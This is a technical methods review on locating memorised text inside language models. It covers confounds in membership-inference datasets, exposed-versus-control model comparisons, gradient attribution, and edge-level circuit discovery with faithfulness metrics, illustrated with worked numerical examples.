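| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Project Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

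WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members are from 2023 onwards, so looking for dates was enough to find 52.3% of members. The Gutenberg members and non-members had similar publication dates, but the website had changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Even without the prefaces, a classifier using only the text found 16.6% of members. In the comparison of adjacent months, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a computer vision conference.

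In a localisation experiment, the same differences could point to components that recognise years, link formats or new topics. Das and colleagues recommend splitting a single dataset at random before training, so that members and non-members differ only by chance. The Pile's official test set makes this possible for Pythia. Any filter applied to one group should also be applied to the other.

Later datasets have not solved the problem. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) used a text-only classifier, with no language model, and reached an AUC of 99.9% on WikiMIA-24, where the best published method had 99.8%. The problem was smaller on WikiMIA-hard, where the classifier reached 57.7% and the best published method 64.0%. However, a low score from one classifier does not show that a dataset is free of such differences. On LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, their classifier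 used only the images and found 1.1% of members at 1% false positives, which is close to chance. Das and colleagues had found 8.9% using the captions.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that text collected afterwards cannot show how a model would have treated a particular passage without training on it. They propose choosing the text at random, for example by adding a random nine-digit number to an article. The unused numbers are then exact counterparts of the chosen one. If a model was not trained on the chosen number, the chance that it is among the $k$ numbers the model ranks highest is at most $k/10^9$. Random choice also rules out differences in date, genre and wording, but researchers have to arrange it before training starts.

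Taking both the memorised and control passages from the training data avoids a difference in membership, but the two sets can still differ in when they appeared in training. Eichin and colleagues took their controls from the end of Pythia's training data, which only the last checkpoint had been trained on, while their memorised passages could come from anywhere in the data. Matching the two sets on position in the training order would prevent this.

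Researchers can apply the text-only test to their own pairs by training a classifier on 80% of the prefixes and testing it on the rest. Near-copies should stay on the same side of the split, because related texts on both sides inflate the score. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books on one side, the AUC for BookMIA fell from 91.4% to 80.3%. Before matching, the classifier should do better than chance, since wording affects which texts a model memorises. If it still does after matching, the words it relies on show what remains to be matched.

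### Crossing memorisation with predictability

Matching for predictability removes it from the comparison, while crossing predictability with memorisation measures the effect of each. The crossed design compares token positions instead of whole passages, because a model would reproduce a passage that was predictable throughout, whereas the passages it fails to reproduce still contain many predictable tokens. A second model that has not seen the passages should be used to identify the predictable positions, since the probabilities from the model under study already include the effect of memory.

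Suppose a researcher removes two attention heads, A and B, one at a time. At each position, the margin is the logit of the token that the unaltered model ranks first minus that of its closest rival, with the same two tokens tracked throughout. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Positions | Margin before removal | Drop without head A | Drop without head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, predictable | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
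| Memorised, hard to predict | 8.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Non-memorised, predictable | 8.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Non-memorised, hard to predict | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

An ordinary comparison would wrongly rank head A above head B. If 90% of the memorised positions but only 10% of the non-memorised ones are predictable, removing head A lowers the margin by an average of 4.62 on memorised text and 1.38 on other text, a difference of 3.24. Removing head B lowers it by an average of 1.74 and 0.20 respectively, a difference of 1.54.

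The crossed design compares like with like. Writing $y$ for the drop, with subscripts M and N for memorised and non-memorised and P and H for predictable and hard to predict, the effects of memorisation and predictability are

$$E_\text{mem} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{MP} - y_{NP}) + (y_{MH} - y_{NH})\right], \qquad E_\text{pred} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{MP} - y_{MH}) + (y_{NP} - y_{NH})\right]$$

For head A, memorisation has an effect of 0.2 and predictability has an effect of 3.8. For head B, the effects are 2.1 and −0.7. Head A supports confident predictions of any kind, while head B matters mainly for memorised text, especially where the token is otherwise hard to predict.

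The averages do not fully correct for the fact that a larger starting margin can fall further. Among the positions that are hard to predict, the memorised ones start with a margin of 8.0 and the others with 2.0. A more direct check compares memorised positions that are hard to predict with non-memorised ones that are predictable. Both groups start at 8.0, but the confidence comes from memory in the first and from ordinary prediction in the second. Removing head A lowers the margin by 1.2 in the first group and 4.8 in the second. Removing head B lowers it by 3.0 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

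The four groups should also have a similar mix of next tokens, duplication levels and genres. Positions from the same passage are not independent, so the researcher should average within each passage first and base the uncertainty on the number of passages. The main practical difficulty may be finding enough memorised positions that are hard to predict, particularly in code and boilerplate, where a model can predict many tokens without having memorised the passage.

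## Comparing the same text with and without training exposure

Matching removes only the differences that a researcher thinks of and can measure. Another design avoids most of the matching by keeping the text fixed and varying the model. The exposed model trains on a passage, and the control model trains on almost the same data without it. Both then receive the same prefix, so genre, rare words and date cannot explain a difference between the two models.

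If $Y_M(x)$ is any measurement of model $M$ on text $x$, such as the log-probability of the continuation, the effect of exposure is

$$\tau(x) = Y_\text{exposed}(x) - Y_\text{control}(x)$$

Researchers call this counterfactual memorisation, because the control model approximates what the exposed model would have done without the passage.

### Two continuations of one checkpoint

Huang and colleagues created pairs of control and exposed models by continuing to train a Pythia checkpoint in two separate runs. The control model received the next batches of the original data. The exposed model received the same batches in the same order, except that new sequences replaced some of the original ones at regular intervals.

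The researchers collected 100 sequences of 256 tokens from material published after 2020, when the Pile's coverage ends. They drew on Wikipedia, BBC News, academic papers, novels and code in three recent programming languages, and checked that no sequence shared 50 or more characters with the Pile. They also made a version of each sequence with its tokens shuffled.

Each inserted sequence appeared once every 10,000 or 50,000 training examples, 40 times in total for the 160-million-parameter model and 20 times for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each run included four to ten of these sequences, which made up less than 0.04% of its data. The researchers ran the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, on a million examples beforehand because a fresh optimiser would have given the first few batches too much influence.

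To measure memorisation, they prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a sequence and recorded the longest correct continuation. They skipped prompts that already contained the first eight tokens of the continuation, which limits the copying problem described in the previous section.

Later checkpoints memorised more than earlier ones from the same number of exposures. Natural sequences were also easier to memorise than shuffled ones, except for the 2.8-billion-parameter model at step 10,000. These results suggest that memorisation draws on what the model has already learned about language. If models used rare token combinations as labels for stored passages, the shuffled sequences should have been easier to memorise.

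### Patching from the exposed model into the control model

To find out which parts of the model do this, Huang and colleagues patched between the two models instead of between two texts:

1. Run the exposed model on a prefix whose continuation it has memorised, and save its activations.
2. Run the control model on the same prefix, and overwrite selected activations with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the control model now predicts the memorised token.

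The experiments used the 160-million-parameter models. They excluded the memorised tokens that the control model already predicted correctly, about 25% of the total, because patching cannot show that a component contributes to a prediction that is correct without patching.

Patching only makes sense if the control model can use the exposed model's activations. To check this, the researchers replaced the control model's residual stream after the last layer with the exposed model's, so the control model only had to convert it to logits. It produced the memorised token 85% of the time, which shows good but imperfect compatibility, given that almost all of the computation came from the exposed model.

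The main experiment measured how far a layer in the control model could stand in for the same layer in the exposed model. For an MLP layer, it compared three patches:

| Patch | Taken from the exposed model | Source of the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Previous residual stream and attention output | Control weights, control input |
| In | The same, plus the MLP input | Control weights, exposed input |
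| Out | The same, plus the MLP output | Exposed model |

If $p$ is the share of tokens for which a patch makes the control model predict the memorised token, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{p_\text{in} - p_\text{none}}{p_\text{out} - p_\text{none}}$$

If the three patches succeed for 20%, 50% and 70% of tokens, the exposed model's MLP output adds 50 percentage points. The control model's own weights can supply 30 of those points, so $R$ is 30/50, or 0.6. For an attention layer, the roles of attention and the MLP are swapped. The ratio is meaningful only if the denominator is reasonably large.

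In the model's layers, numbered 0 to 11, most attention and MLP components scored above 50%, but the MLP components in layers 1 and 3 and the attention components in layers 1 and 4 scored around 30%. Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation mostly reuses computation learned from general text, and that the low-scoring components probably store memorised information.

A high ratio shows that a layer can process its input without the weight changes caused by exposure, but that input may still contain memorised information. Lower layers may add information specific to the passage, which later layers process as they would any other text. Even in the low-scoring layers, the control model's weights supplied almost a third of the effect, so these components do not hold the memory by themselves.

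Other work also points to the lower layers. Eichin and colleagues found that after they removed head 0 in layer 0 of a smaller model, it could reproduce only six of 64 passages, five recited and one recollected. Removing a head from the first layer could also damage ordinary prediction, which a count of reproduced passages would not measure.

An attention head can be necessary for recitation without storing the text. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues froze the attention heads and trained only the MLP layers. The model could still memorise sequences that appeared once every 10,000 examples, though not those that appeared once every 50,000. The heads helped produce the memorised text even though their weights did not change while the model was trained on it.

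Cross-model patching could produce one or two memorised tokens but almost never four. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the information is spread across tokens. The experimental design may also contribute to the failure, because it patches only the prefix, and the control model processes each newly generated token with its own weights. A patch after the last layer can affect only the next token, since later positions don't use that layer's output. Patching the position of each new token during generation would separate these explanations.

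### When two models can exchange activations

Researchers have used similar methods where no suitable second prompt exists. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies a model trained on contradictory biographies. No other prompt to that model would have given a clean version of a person's details, so the clean activations came from a second model, trained from the same checkpoint on one consistent biography per person.

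*Reason to Rote* (2025) patches in the opposite direction. It replaces the MLP activations of a model that has memorised incorrect labels with activations from before it memorised them. A second condition uses MLP activations from a randomly chosen prompt. If both patches disrupt the memorised answers equally, the cause may be the general disturbance rather than the removal of what the model learned. The same control would be useful for verbatim text.

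Activations can be incompatible even between a model and a version tuned from it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) patched activations into a base Qwen model from a version tuned by reinforcement learning with spurious rewards. Patching the MLP layers recovered more accuracy than patching attention heads, but the benefit declined from layer 21 onwards. According to the paper, this was because the base model's later layers could no longer process the tuned model's outputs. A failed patch at one of these layers therefore does not show that the layer is unimportant.

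An MLP output in the tuned model reflects changes in all the layers before it, so the paper also goes too far in treating the successful MLP patches as confirmation that these layers are the main store of the learned knowledge. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes copying activations from copying weights for a fixed input. Copying one component's weights gives more direct evidence about what training changed in that component. The ratio $R$ addresses the same question by comparing the two models' versions of one layer on the same input.

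### Random insertion in larger models

Continuing training from a checkpoint takes less compute than training from scratch, but it covers only the end of training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained both exposed and control models from scratch. Their four core pairs of models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The text inserted into the exposed models' training data includes book passages, biographies, chats and test questions.

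They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some smaller datasets used only powers of 16. Before training, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, so that each text's assigned count would be close to its true count. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

With random assignment, researchers can also use the exposed model alone to compare texts that have many copies in the training data with texts that have none. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) proves that the difference in their average scores is an unbiased estimate of the average effect of exposure if both groups would have had the same expected score without exposure. Random assignment satisfies this condition, which usually fails when old Wikipedia articles are compared with new ones.

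The Hubble data includes pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, which are especially suitable for contrastive comparisons. Wei and colleagues randomly chose one sentence from each pair and inserted it into the exposed model's training data. Running both sentences through both models gives four results. A component that responds only to differences in wording should behave similarly in the two models, while one involved in memorisation should respond differently to the inserted sentence in the exposed model.

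The number of copies determines whether there is anything to locate. To measure this, Wei and colleagues used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

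In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the loss was tested as a way to distinguish inserted passages of unpopular books from passages with no copies in the training data. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.54 for one copy, 0.73 for 16 and above 0.99 for 64. Texts with one copy could therefore serve as members that the model has barely memorised, and those with 64 or more as candidates for memorised text. These candidates still have to pass a reproduction test, because the loss can reveal exposure before a model can reproduce any of the text.

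Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models that saw the inserted texts only during part of training. A model that saw them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one that saw them throughout. Researchers could compare two of these models on a passage that both saw equally often but only one can reproduce. This would separate the ability to reproduce a passage from having trained on it, which a comparison with an unexposed model cannot do.

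Patching between Hubble models may be harder than in Huang and colleagues' experiment, because the Hubble pairs received different data throughout training, while Huang and colleagues' models separated only near the end. Patching after the last layer would be a useful first test of whether activations are still interchangeable within a Hubble pair.

### Changing the pressure to memorise

*Memory Dial* keeps the number of exposures constant and changes how strongly training rewards confidence in the correct token. Its loss is

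$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_\text{standard} + \alpha\,L_\text{sharpened}$$

where the sharpened loss divides every logit by 0.1 before computing the probabilities. The researchers inserted 50 questions from each of five benchmarks into the training data and held out 950. In all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on the inserted questions rose with α. Accuracy on the others changed little, falling for example from 43.6% to 43.1% for the smallest model on a science benchmark.

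This design can show how internal activity changes as memorisation becomes stronger, but it has no unexposed control. Ordinary training already causes some memorisation at α = 0, and a higher α affects every training example as well as the inserted ones. A higher α also makes the model's output less varied. The average word overlap between continuations of the same prompt rose from 0.37 to 0.53 as α went from 0 to 1.

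The perplexity of unseen text minus that of seen text fell from 5.70 to 0.58 as α rose. The paper treats this smaller gap as a sign of stronger memorisation, but memorising the seen text should normally widen the gap. The change in the loss function may explain the drop, because dividing the logits by 0.1 lets the model reach the same loss with logit differences one tenth as large. For the same reason, logit differences from patching are not directly comparable across values of α.

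### Checking the likelihood difference with planted text

Comparing the exposed and control models also tests the score $\omega_t$, the difference between the log-probabilities that a target model and a reference model give to a token. Zhang and colleagues proposed this score for locating memorised positions and tested it with canaries, which are texts planted in the training data for measurement. They trained pairs of models with the random seed controlled, and only one model in each pair was trained on the canary. The inclusion gain at a token is how much including the canary in training increases the token's probability.

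The researchers tested whether $\omega_t$ could pick out the 10% of positions with the largest inclusion gain, and it did so with an AUROC of 0.99. Some of this agreement is built in, since both quantities measure how exposure changes a token's probability. A stricter test used scores from a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models to predict gains measured separately at 6.9 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.48 for the target model's confidence alone. Confidence fails for the same reason as in the earlier phone number example.

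Predicting where exposure changes the model's top token was harder, with an AUROC of 0.83 in the first test and 0.81 across model sizes. These changes matter because verbatim reproduction depends on the memorised token ranking first.

The reference model does not have to match the target model exactly. In a separate test of whole sequences, the AUROC was 1.00 whether the reference was a matched unexposed model, one trained from a different seed or one trained on different data. It fell to 0.58 when the reference was a copy of the target with noise added. The copy disagreed with the target but had the same exposure to the text. In another test, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.49 as the reference became more exposed to the sequences. The score therefore depends on a difference in exposure, and a reference that was exposed to the text elsewhere can hide the positions of interest.

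### Subtracting the changes that all texts share

Often the only available control is the same model before training. But training changes much more than the model's exposure to one passage, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. For example, in *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to maths problems. After 20 steps, the model's loss on the written solutions to 64 problems in the training set had risen by 0.56 nats per token, but its loss on 64 held-out problems had risen by almost exactly the same amount.

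Difference-in-differences removes such shared changes. If $\Delta X$ is the change in a measurement from before training to after it, the estimate is

$$\text{DiD}[X] = \overline{\Delta X}_\text{members} - \overline{\Delta X}_\text{non-members}$$

By this measure, the loss shows almost no effect of membership, but accuracy shows one. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out ones, a difference-in-differences of 2.9 − (−4.4) = 7.3 percentage points. With only 64 problems in each group, the size of this effect is uncertain.

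Dai and colleagues also separate information that can be decoded from a layer from information that the model uses. At each layer, they measure how well the residual stream predicts the next token in two ways:

$$D = \overline{L_\text{frequency} - L_\text{probe}}, \qquad U = \overline{L_\text{frequency} - L_\text{output}}$$

Here $L_\text{frequency}$ is the loss from guessing by token frequency alone. $L_\text{probe}$ is the loss of a linear classifier trained on that layer's residual stream. $L_\text{output}$ is the loss from applying the model's final conversion to logits directly to the same residual stream. A layer with high $D$ and low $U$ contains information about the next token in a form that the final conversion cannot yet decode.

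On the maths problems, the researchers compared the reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the full solutions. In the deep layers, fine-tuning raised $D$ by 0.04 nats more for members than for non-members, and $U$ by 0.18 nats more. Under reinforcement learning, these differences were only 0.002 and 0.03 nats. Training on a problem has little effect on the probability of its solution if the training signal never includes that solution.

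They also tested methods that train a model to reconstruct candidate texts to reveal whether it had already been trained on them. These methods mainly affected $U$. For localisation, this suggests that a component can make memorised information easier to read out without adding any. This conclusion is tentative because a linear classifier may miss information that the layer contains. The study also concerns whether a text was in the training data, not whether the model can reproduce it verbatim.

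Dai and colleagues then patched the residual stream in both directions between the original model and one trained with a reconstruction method. On a set of olympiad problems, the effect of membership emerged between layers 8 and 20. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the result at layer 20 was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from −3.0 to 0.6, because the calculation divides by the total effect of membership, which was close to zero. The ratio $R$ can become unstable in the same way.

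### Checks on the text and the labels

Before these experiments, Dai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise members from the activations of publicly released models, and added two checks. One was a text-only classifier of the kind Das and colleagues used. For the other, they retrained the activation classifier after shuffling the member and non-member labels. Its performance should then fall to chance. If it does not, the classifier may be fitting noise or the evaluation may be faulty.

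On the WikiMIA-2024-Hard dataset, the classifier using activations reached an AUROC of 0.78, well above the text-only classifier. This is weak evidence of exposure, because the two groups differ in date, and activations can represent dates and topics that a simple word-based classifier misses. Applying the same method to a model trained on neither group would be a better check.

Difference-in-differences has a similar weakness because it assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without exposure. Random assignment makes this likely. Dai and colleagues divided the olympiad problems randomly, but their AIME data contains 120 members and 30 non-members from five years with 30 problems each, which suggests that they held out one whole year. If that year's problems differ in style or difficulty, general training could affect the two groups differently.

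### Costs and side effects

The main drawback is computing time. Huang and colleagues needed about 3 hours on one A100 processor to train the 160-million-parameter model on a million examples, and 16 hours for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Hubble took 200,000 hours on the same type of processor. The cross-model patching results come from the smallest of these models. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise text from fewer copies, so the location of memorised information may also change with size.

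Inserted text differs from text that a model memorises naturally. Huang and colleagues trained on windows of 256 tokens, the same length as their inserted sequences, so each copy apparently began at the start of a window. Xu and colleagues found that recall can depend heavily on the opening tokens when a text always appears in this position. Some of the low-layer effects could therefore reflect recognition of a fixed starting point. Hubble places its texts between ordinary documents, so their positions vary, but it never splits them across two windows as normal training does. Natural duplicates also tend to vary slightly in wording and have different surrounding text.

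Exposure can also change how a model handles other text. In Hubble, the exposed models became less accurate on unseen questions from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, after training on other WinoGrande questions. They did even worse on near-copies of the inserted questions that differed in a small detail. A component that differs between the exposed and control models may therefore be involved in these side effects rather than in reciting the passage. The two models also differ slightly in most of their weights, so comparing them does not provide a known storage site, which some benchmarks create.

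Giving both models something to memorise would remove many of these side effects. A researcher could randomly divide the new passages into sets 1 and 2, insert set 1 into model A and set 2 into model B, and compute

$$(Y_A - Y_B)_\text{set 1} - (Y_A - Y_B)_\text{set 2}$$

A general effect of training on repeated text would be similar in both models and mostly cancel, as would any constant difference between them. An effect specific to the inserted passages would remain, because its contribution to the difference between the models would change sign from one set to the other. Hubble already allows a rough version of this test, because Wei and colleagues trained three additional 1-billion-parameter models, each exposed to only the copyright, privacy or test-question material. Those sets differ in genre, so a new pair of models with randomly divided passages would give a cleaner result.

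## From pairs to model components

To locate memorised text, researchers need a score for each part of the model, because a difference in behaviour between two texts or two models does not by itself identify a location. The main claims about memorised text come from two scoring methods. Gradient attribution measures how strongly the model's error on a passage depends on each weight. Circuit discovery estimates how the output would change if the information passed from one component to another were changed.

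### Gradients on memorised text

Stoehr and colleagues divided each of GPT-Neo 125M's 12 layers into 50 parts. Each attention head has four weight matrices. Its query and key matrices determine which earlier positions it attends to, its value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and its output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. The other two parts are the matrices of the MLP layer. For part $c$ of layer $l$, the score is the largest absolute gradient of any weight in it:

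$$\text{score}_{l,c} = \max_d \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{l,c,d}} \right|$$

where $L$ is the negative log-likelihood of the 50-token continuation. The researchers averaged these scores over 50 memorised passages and, separately, over 50 non-memorised ones.

The gradients were smaller overall on memorised text, as expected. At each position, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This gradient is −0.05 when $p$ is 0.95 and −0.7 when $p$ is 0.3. Every weight's gradient depends on these logit gradients, so confident predictions tend to produce small gradients throughout the model, whatever the reason for the confidence.

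The claim about location therefore rests on how the gradients are distributed across layers. Suppose the lower, middle and upper layers have gradients of 3, 2 and 1 on memorised text and 4, 6 and 10 on other text. Every gradient is smaller on the memorised text, but the lower layers account for half of the total there and a fifth on the other text. Stoehr and colleagues found this kind of shift towards the lower layers. Their abstract describes the lower-layer gradients as larger for memorised text, but a figure caption describes them as smaller. The main text and appendix support interpreting the claim as one about each layer's share of the total gradient.

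A shift in shares could still come from two of the confounds discussed earlier, predictability and the amount of code in the memorised set.

### A contrastive objective

To isolate the weights involved in memorisation, Stoehr and colleagues combined both kinds of text in one objective:

$$\text{CO} = -L(x^M; \theta) + D_\text{KL}\big(x^{N}; \theta, \theta_0\big)$$

Here $x^M$ is a memorised passage, $x^N$ is a batch of non-memorised ones, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\theta_0$ their original values. The KL divergence $D_\text{KL}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities are from the original ones. Minimising the objective raises the loss on the memorised passage while limiting changes to the output on the other passages. The researchers aggregated the gradients over 50 memorised passages, each with a new random batch of non-memorised text.

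The second term has less influence on the scores than it seems to. Before any weight changes, $\theta$ equals $\theta_0$, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The gradient of the whole objective is then the ordinary gradient on the memorised passage with its sign reversed, and taking absolute values removes the sign. If the researchers computed the scores at the original weights, as their description suggests, the non-memorised text did not affect the scores. This would explain why the contrastive scores closely resembled the ordinary ones, and it would mean the two sets are not independent evidence.

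The control term starts to matter once the weights change, as when the researchers use the objective to make the model unlearn passages. One could build the contrast into the scores themselves by dividing each part's share of the gradient on memorised text by its share on matched non-memorised text.

### The case for head 2 of layer 1

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out most in both sets of scores. Each score is a maximum, so at least one of the matrix's roughly 49,000 weights had an unusually large gradient, but the rest may be unremarkable.

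Stoehr and colleagues called it a memorisation head for two further reasons. On the notice about Washington headlines, gradients with respect to the head's activations were large at "Subscribe" and "Washington" but not at neighbouring tokens such as "of", where most other heads in the layer had large gradients. The other reason was the correlation of −0.97 between the head's attention and token frequency.

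That correlation is less striking than it looks. The researchers added up the attention that the head gave to each of 50 frequency ranks, from rarest to most common, and correlated the totals with the ranks, rather than correlating attention with frequency token by token. Adding up over thousands of passages averages out the variation between individual tokens, so the head may follow rarity much less closely in any one passage. Ties also inflate the figure. Tokens with the same frequency share a rank, which often leaves the highest ranks empty, and an empty rank receives no attention from any head. This pushes the correlation in the negative direction for all heads, so it cannot explain why head 2 differs from its neighbours, several of which favour punctuation and common words.

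The evidence also concerns different parts of the head. Its keys and queries produce the preference for rare words, while the gradient scores single out its value matrix. The activation gradients connect the two, but the published illustration covers only one passage.

Activation patching did not confirm the result. When Stoehr and colleagues patched between a memorised prefix and a copy with one token changed, they identified other components, as they acknowledge in their discussion of earlier work. Their limitations section nevertheless says that the different methods identified similar components. The disagreement doesn't refute the claim, because they patched only at the changed token, and head 2 may draw on several rare words at once. But the gradient result needs more support where the two methods disagree, because patching measures the effect of an actual replacement, whereas a gradient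 predicts the effect of a very small change.

### Evidence from larger models

Eichin and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the lower layers in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured the alignment score described earlier and how strongly the loss on a passage would respond to weight changes. For memorised passages in Pythia-1B, both measures were highest in the lower layers. MLP layers had the highest alignment of any layer type, with memorised passages scoring about twice as high as the controls.

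Their next experiment shows why a high score needs a causal check. When they ranked weights by how much each had contributed to learning the passages, the input embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors, dominated the top of the list. Setting those weights to zero damaged ordinary prediction as fast as it stopped recitation, so the researchers concluded that the embeddings' high scores were a by-product of training. When they excluded the embeddings, setting about 0.002% of Pythia-1B's weights to zero stopped all the recitation they tested and raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1. Most of these weights were in attention layers, although alignment, another score from the same analysis, had been highest in the MLP layers.

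Removing a single low-layer head stopped most recitation only in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Eichin and colleagues see a similarity to head 2 in this result, but the head they removed from one of the smaller models was in the first layer, and nobody has shown that it has the same function as head 2.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro argue that no narrow set of heads is critical, because removing either of two different sets suppressed recitation in Pythia-2.8B. They chose one set of 396 heads with Wikipedia text and another of 249 heads with LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. With the second set removed, the model could still reproduce 6,995 of 20,000 passages from a 32-token prefix. However, two random sets of these sizes would share about 96 of the model's 1,024 heads, so a few critical heads could easily belong to both. Testing the heads unique to each set would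 settle this.

Activity in the last layers is harder to link to memorisation. Chen and colleagues decoded a next-token prediction from each layer of several models. The correct token's probability rose sharply in the later layers for both memorised and unmemorised sequences, so they attribute the rise mainly to the general process of producing output. Memorised tokens still had higher probabilities, often by more than 0.5, and became predictable well before the final layer.

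### Scoring connections between components

Lasy and colleagues worked with the edges between components, a finer unit than the head or layer. They treated a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, where each edge carries one node's output to the input of a later node. GPT-Neo 125M has about 32,500 edges. Patching an edge changes what one component receives from another without changing what the sender passes to all other components.

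Patching every edge separately would take tens of thousands of runs for each pair of texts, so Lasy and colleagues estimated the effects with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$S(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v} \right|_{\,e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted inputs, $h_v$ is the input to $v$, and $M$ is the quantity of interest, such as the logit of the memorised token. The letters $e$ and $e'$ stand for the token embeddings of the two inputs. Like ordinary attribution patching, the score multiplies the change in what $u$ sends by the output's sensitivity to what $v$ receives, but it averages that sensitivity over $m = 5$ points on a straight line between the two inputs.

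Averaging gradients helps when the output stops responding to the activation beyond some level. Suppose the output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, and the activation is 3 on one input and 0 on the other. Replacing one activation with the other changes the output by 1. The output is flat at an activation of 3, so a single gradient taken there gives an estimated effect of 0. The gradients at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.2, and multiplying it by the activation difference of 3 gives an estimate of 0.6, which is much closer to the true effect but still too small.

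Part of the remaining error arises because EAP-IG weights all the points equally, even if the activation changes much more between some of them than between others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes weighting each gradient by the actual change in the activation over that step. The paper proves that when an output is a sum of separate branches, this weighting always ranks the branches by their true patching effects, while EAP-IG may not. Circuits found with the new scores also changed no more between samples of prompts than those found with EAP-IG, and sometimes less.

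### Faithfulness and the 85% threshold

After scoring the edges, Lasy and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked edges that reached 85% faithfulness. Faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_c - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $b$ is the full model's result on the clean input, $b'$ its result on the corrupted input and $m_c$ the result with the circuit. If the full model has a logit difference of 2.0 on the clean input and −1.0 on the corrupted one, and the circuit gives 1.55, then

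$$F = \frac{1.55 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{2.55}{3.0} = 0.85$$

and the circuit just passes.

The ratio becomes unstable when the two inputs give nearly the same result. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the circuit's result changes $F$ by 0.03. If the clean and corrupted results were 2.0 and 1.9, the same error would change $F$ by 1, so a circuit result of 2.1 would score 2 and one of 1.8 would score −1. Pairs without a real contrast, which may make up a third of some branch datasets, are likely to produce such scores.

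How researchers average across pairs then matters a great deal. For example, if one pair has a clean result of 4, a corrupted result of 0 and a circuit result of 3.4, and another has 0.1, 0 and 0.5, their separate scores are 0.85 and 5, which average 2.93. Averaging the results first and then dividing gives 0.95. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* documents the same problem in a well-known circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence. Its discoverers reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. On individual prompts, the figure sometimes reached tens of thousands of per cent, and patching edges instead of whole components pushed the median well above 100%.

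A circuit with an extreme score is not necessarily bad. In *Demystifying Variance*, extreme scores occurred mostly where the denominator was close to zero, and the raw gap between the circuit and the full model tended to be smaller in those cases. The erratic scores are a problem for a binary search, which relies on added edges improving the circuit. For one prompt in that study, a circuit of 31 edges had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but a larger circuit was off by about 80. Averaging over many pairs smooths these jumps but does not guarantee that the score rises steadily.

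### Circuit sizes

Lasy and colleagues used their decision and branch datasets to look for circuits. The decision dataset concerns the token that leads into a memorised passage. The branch dataset compares a text that has followed the memorised passage with one that has departed from it.

| Dataset and direction | Edges scored by | Faithfulness measured by | Edges | Share of model | Faithfulness |
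|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, noising | Logit difference | Logit difference | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| Decision, noising | Memorised logit | Logit difference | 332 | 1.02% | 0.89 |
| Decision, noising | Logit difference | Memorised logit | 3,769 | 11.60% | 0.86 |
| Decision, noising | Memorised logit | Memorised logit | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.89 |
| Decision, denoising | Logit difference | Predicted logit | 5,614 | 17.28% | 0.93 |
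| Decision, denoising | Memorised logit | Predicted logit | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.94 |
| Branch, noising | Memorised logit | Memorised logit | 78 | 0.24% | 0.96 |
| Branch, noising | Memorised logit | Accuracy | 14 | 0.04% | 0.98 |
| Branch, denoising | Memorised logit | Memorised logit | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| Branch, denoising | Memorised logit | Accuracy | 14 | 0.04% | 1.00 |

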